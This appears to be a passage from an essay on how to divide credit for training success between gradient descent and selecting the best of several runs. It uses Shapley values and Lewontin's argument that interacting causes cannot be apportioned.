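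The third and fourth rows each take one loop for granted. A machine-learning engineer would probably never consider training a large network without gradients, so for them selection accounts for all of the improvement. For someone who usually tests ten random networks, gradient descent accounts for all of it.

The last two rows describe the same ten runs as the first. Gradient descent computes a gradient and then takes a step, and neither is useful without the other. If we count them as separate parts, each gets 0.37 and selection's share falls to 0.22. We could just as reasonably divide selection into the nine extra runs and the test used to choose among them, since these are also useless without each other. Selection's share then rises to 0.45. Its share can therefore double just because we list the parts differently.

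The Shapley value also gives gradient descent at least half of the credit whenever neither guessing nor selection works without gradient descent. If a single run succeeds with probability p and the whole procedure succeeds with probability P, gradient descent gets (P + p)/2 and selection gets (P − p)/2. Suppose only one run in a million works, and a developer tries five million. The procedure then succeeds 99.3% of the time. The credit is split almost equally, even though most people would say that the training method is extremely unreliable and that the procedure succeeds because of the repeated attempts.

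### Bricks and mortar

Lewontin (1974) gives a general reason for these difficulties in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. When causes interact, no fact about a single outcome determines how much each contributed. He was criticising attempts to divide a trait between genes and environment. If two people build a wall by laying bricks side by side, we can count the bricks each of them laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to divide the wall between them by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick.

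Selecting the best of ten training runs adds nothing if every run would fail or every run would succeed. It helps most when only some would succeed, so how much selection contributes depends on how good gradient descent already is.

Scientists often ask instead what explains the variation among many cases. Lewontin argues that the answer holds only for the range of genes and environments in the population they studied. Jordan's image classifiers illustrate the same problem in training, because seeds made a much larger real difference at the higher of two learning rates. Someone who studied only the lower rate would conclude that seeds hardly matter.

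Lewontin's objection does not apply to questions about the effect of a specific change from a specific starting point. Suppose a developer can either add one more run or improve the recipe so that each run works 40% of the time instead of 30%. For a developer with one run, a second run raises the chance that at least one works by 21 percentage points, and the better recipe raises it by 10. For a developer with ten runs, an eleventh adds 0.8 points and the better recipe adds 2.2.
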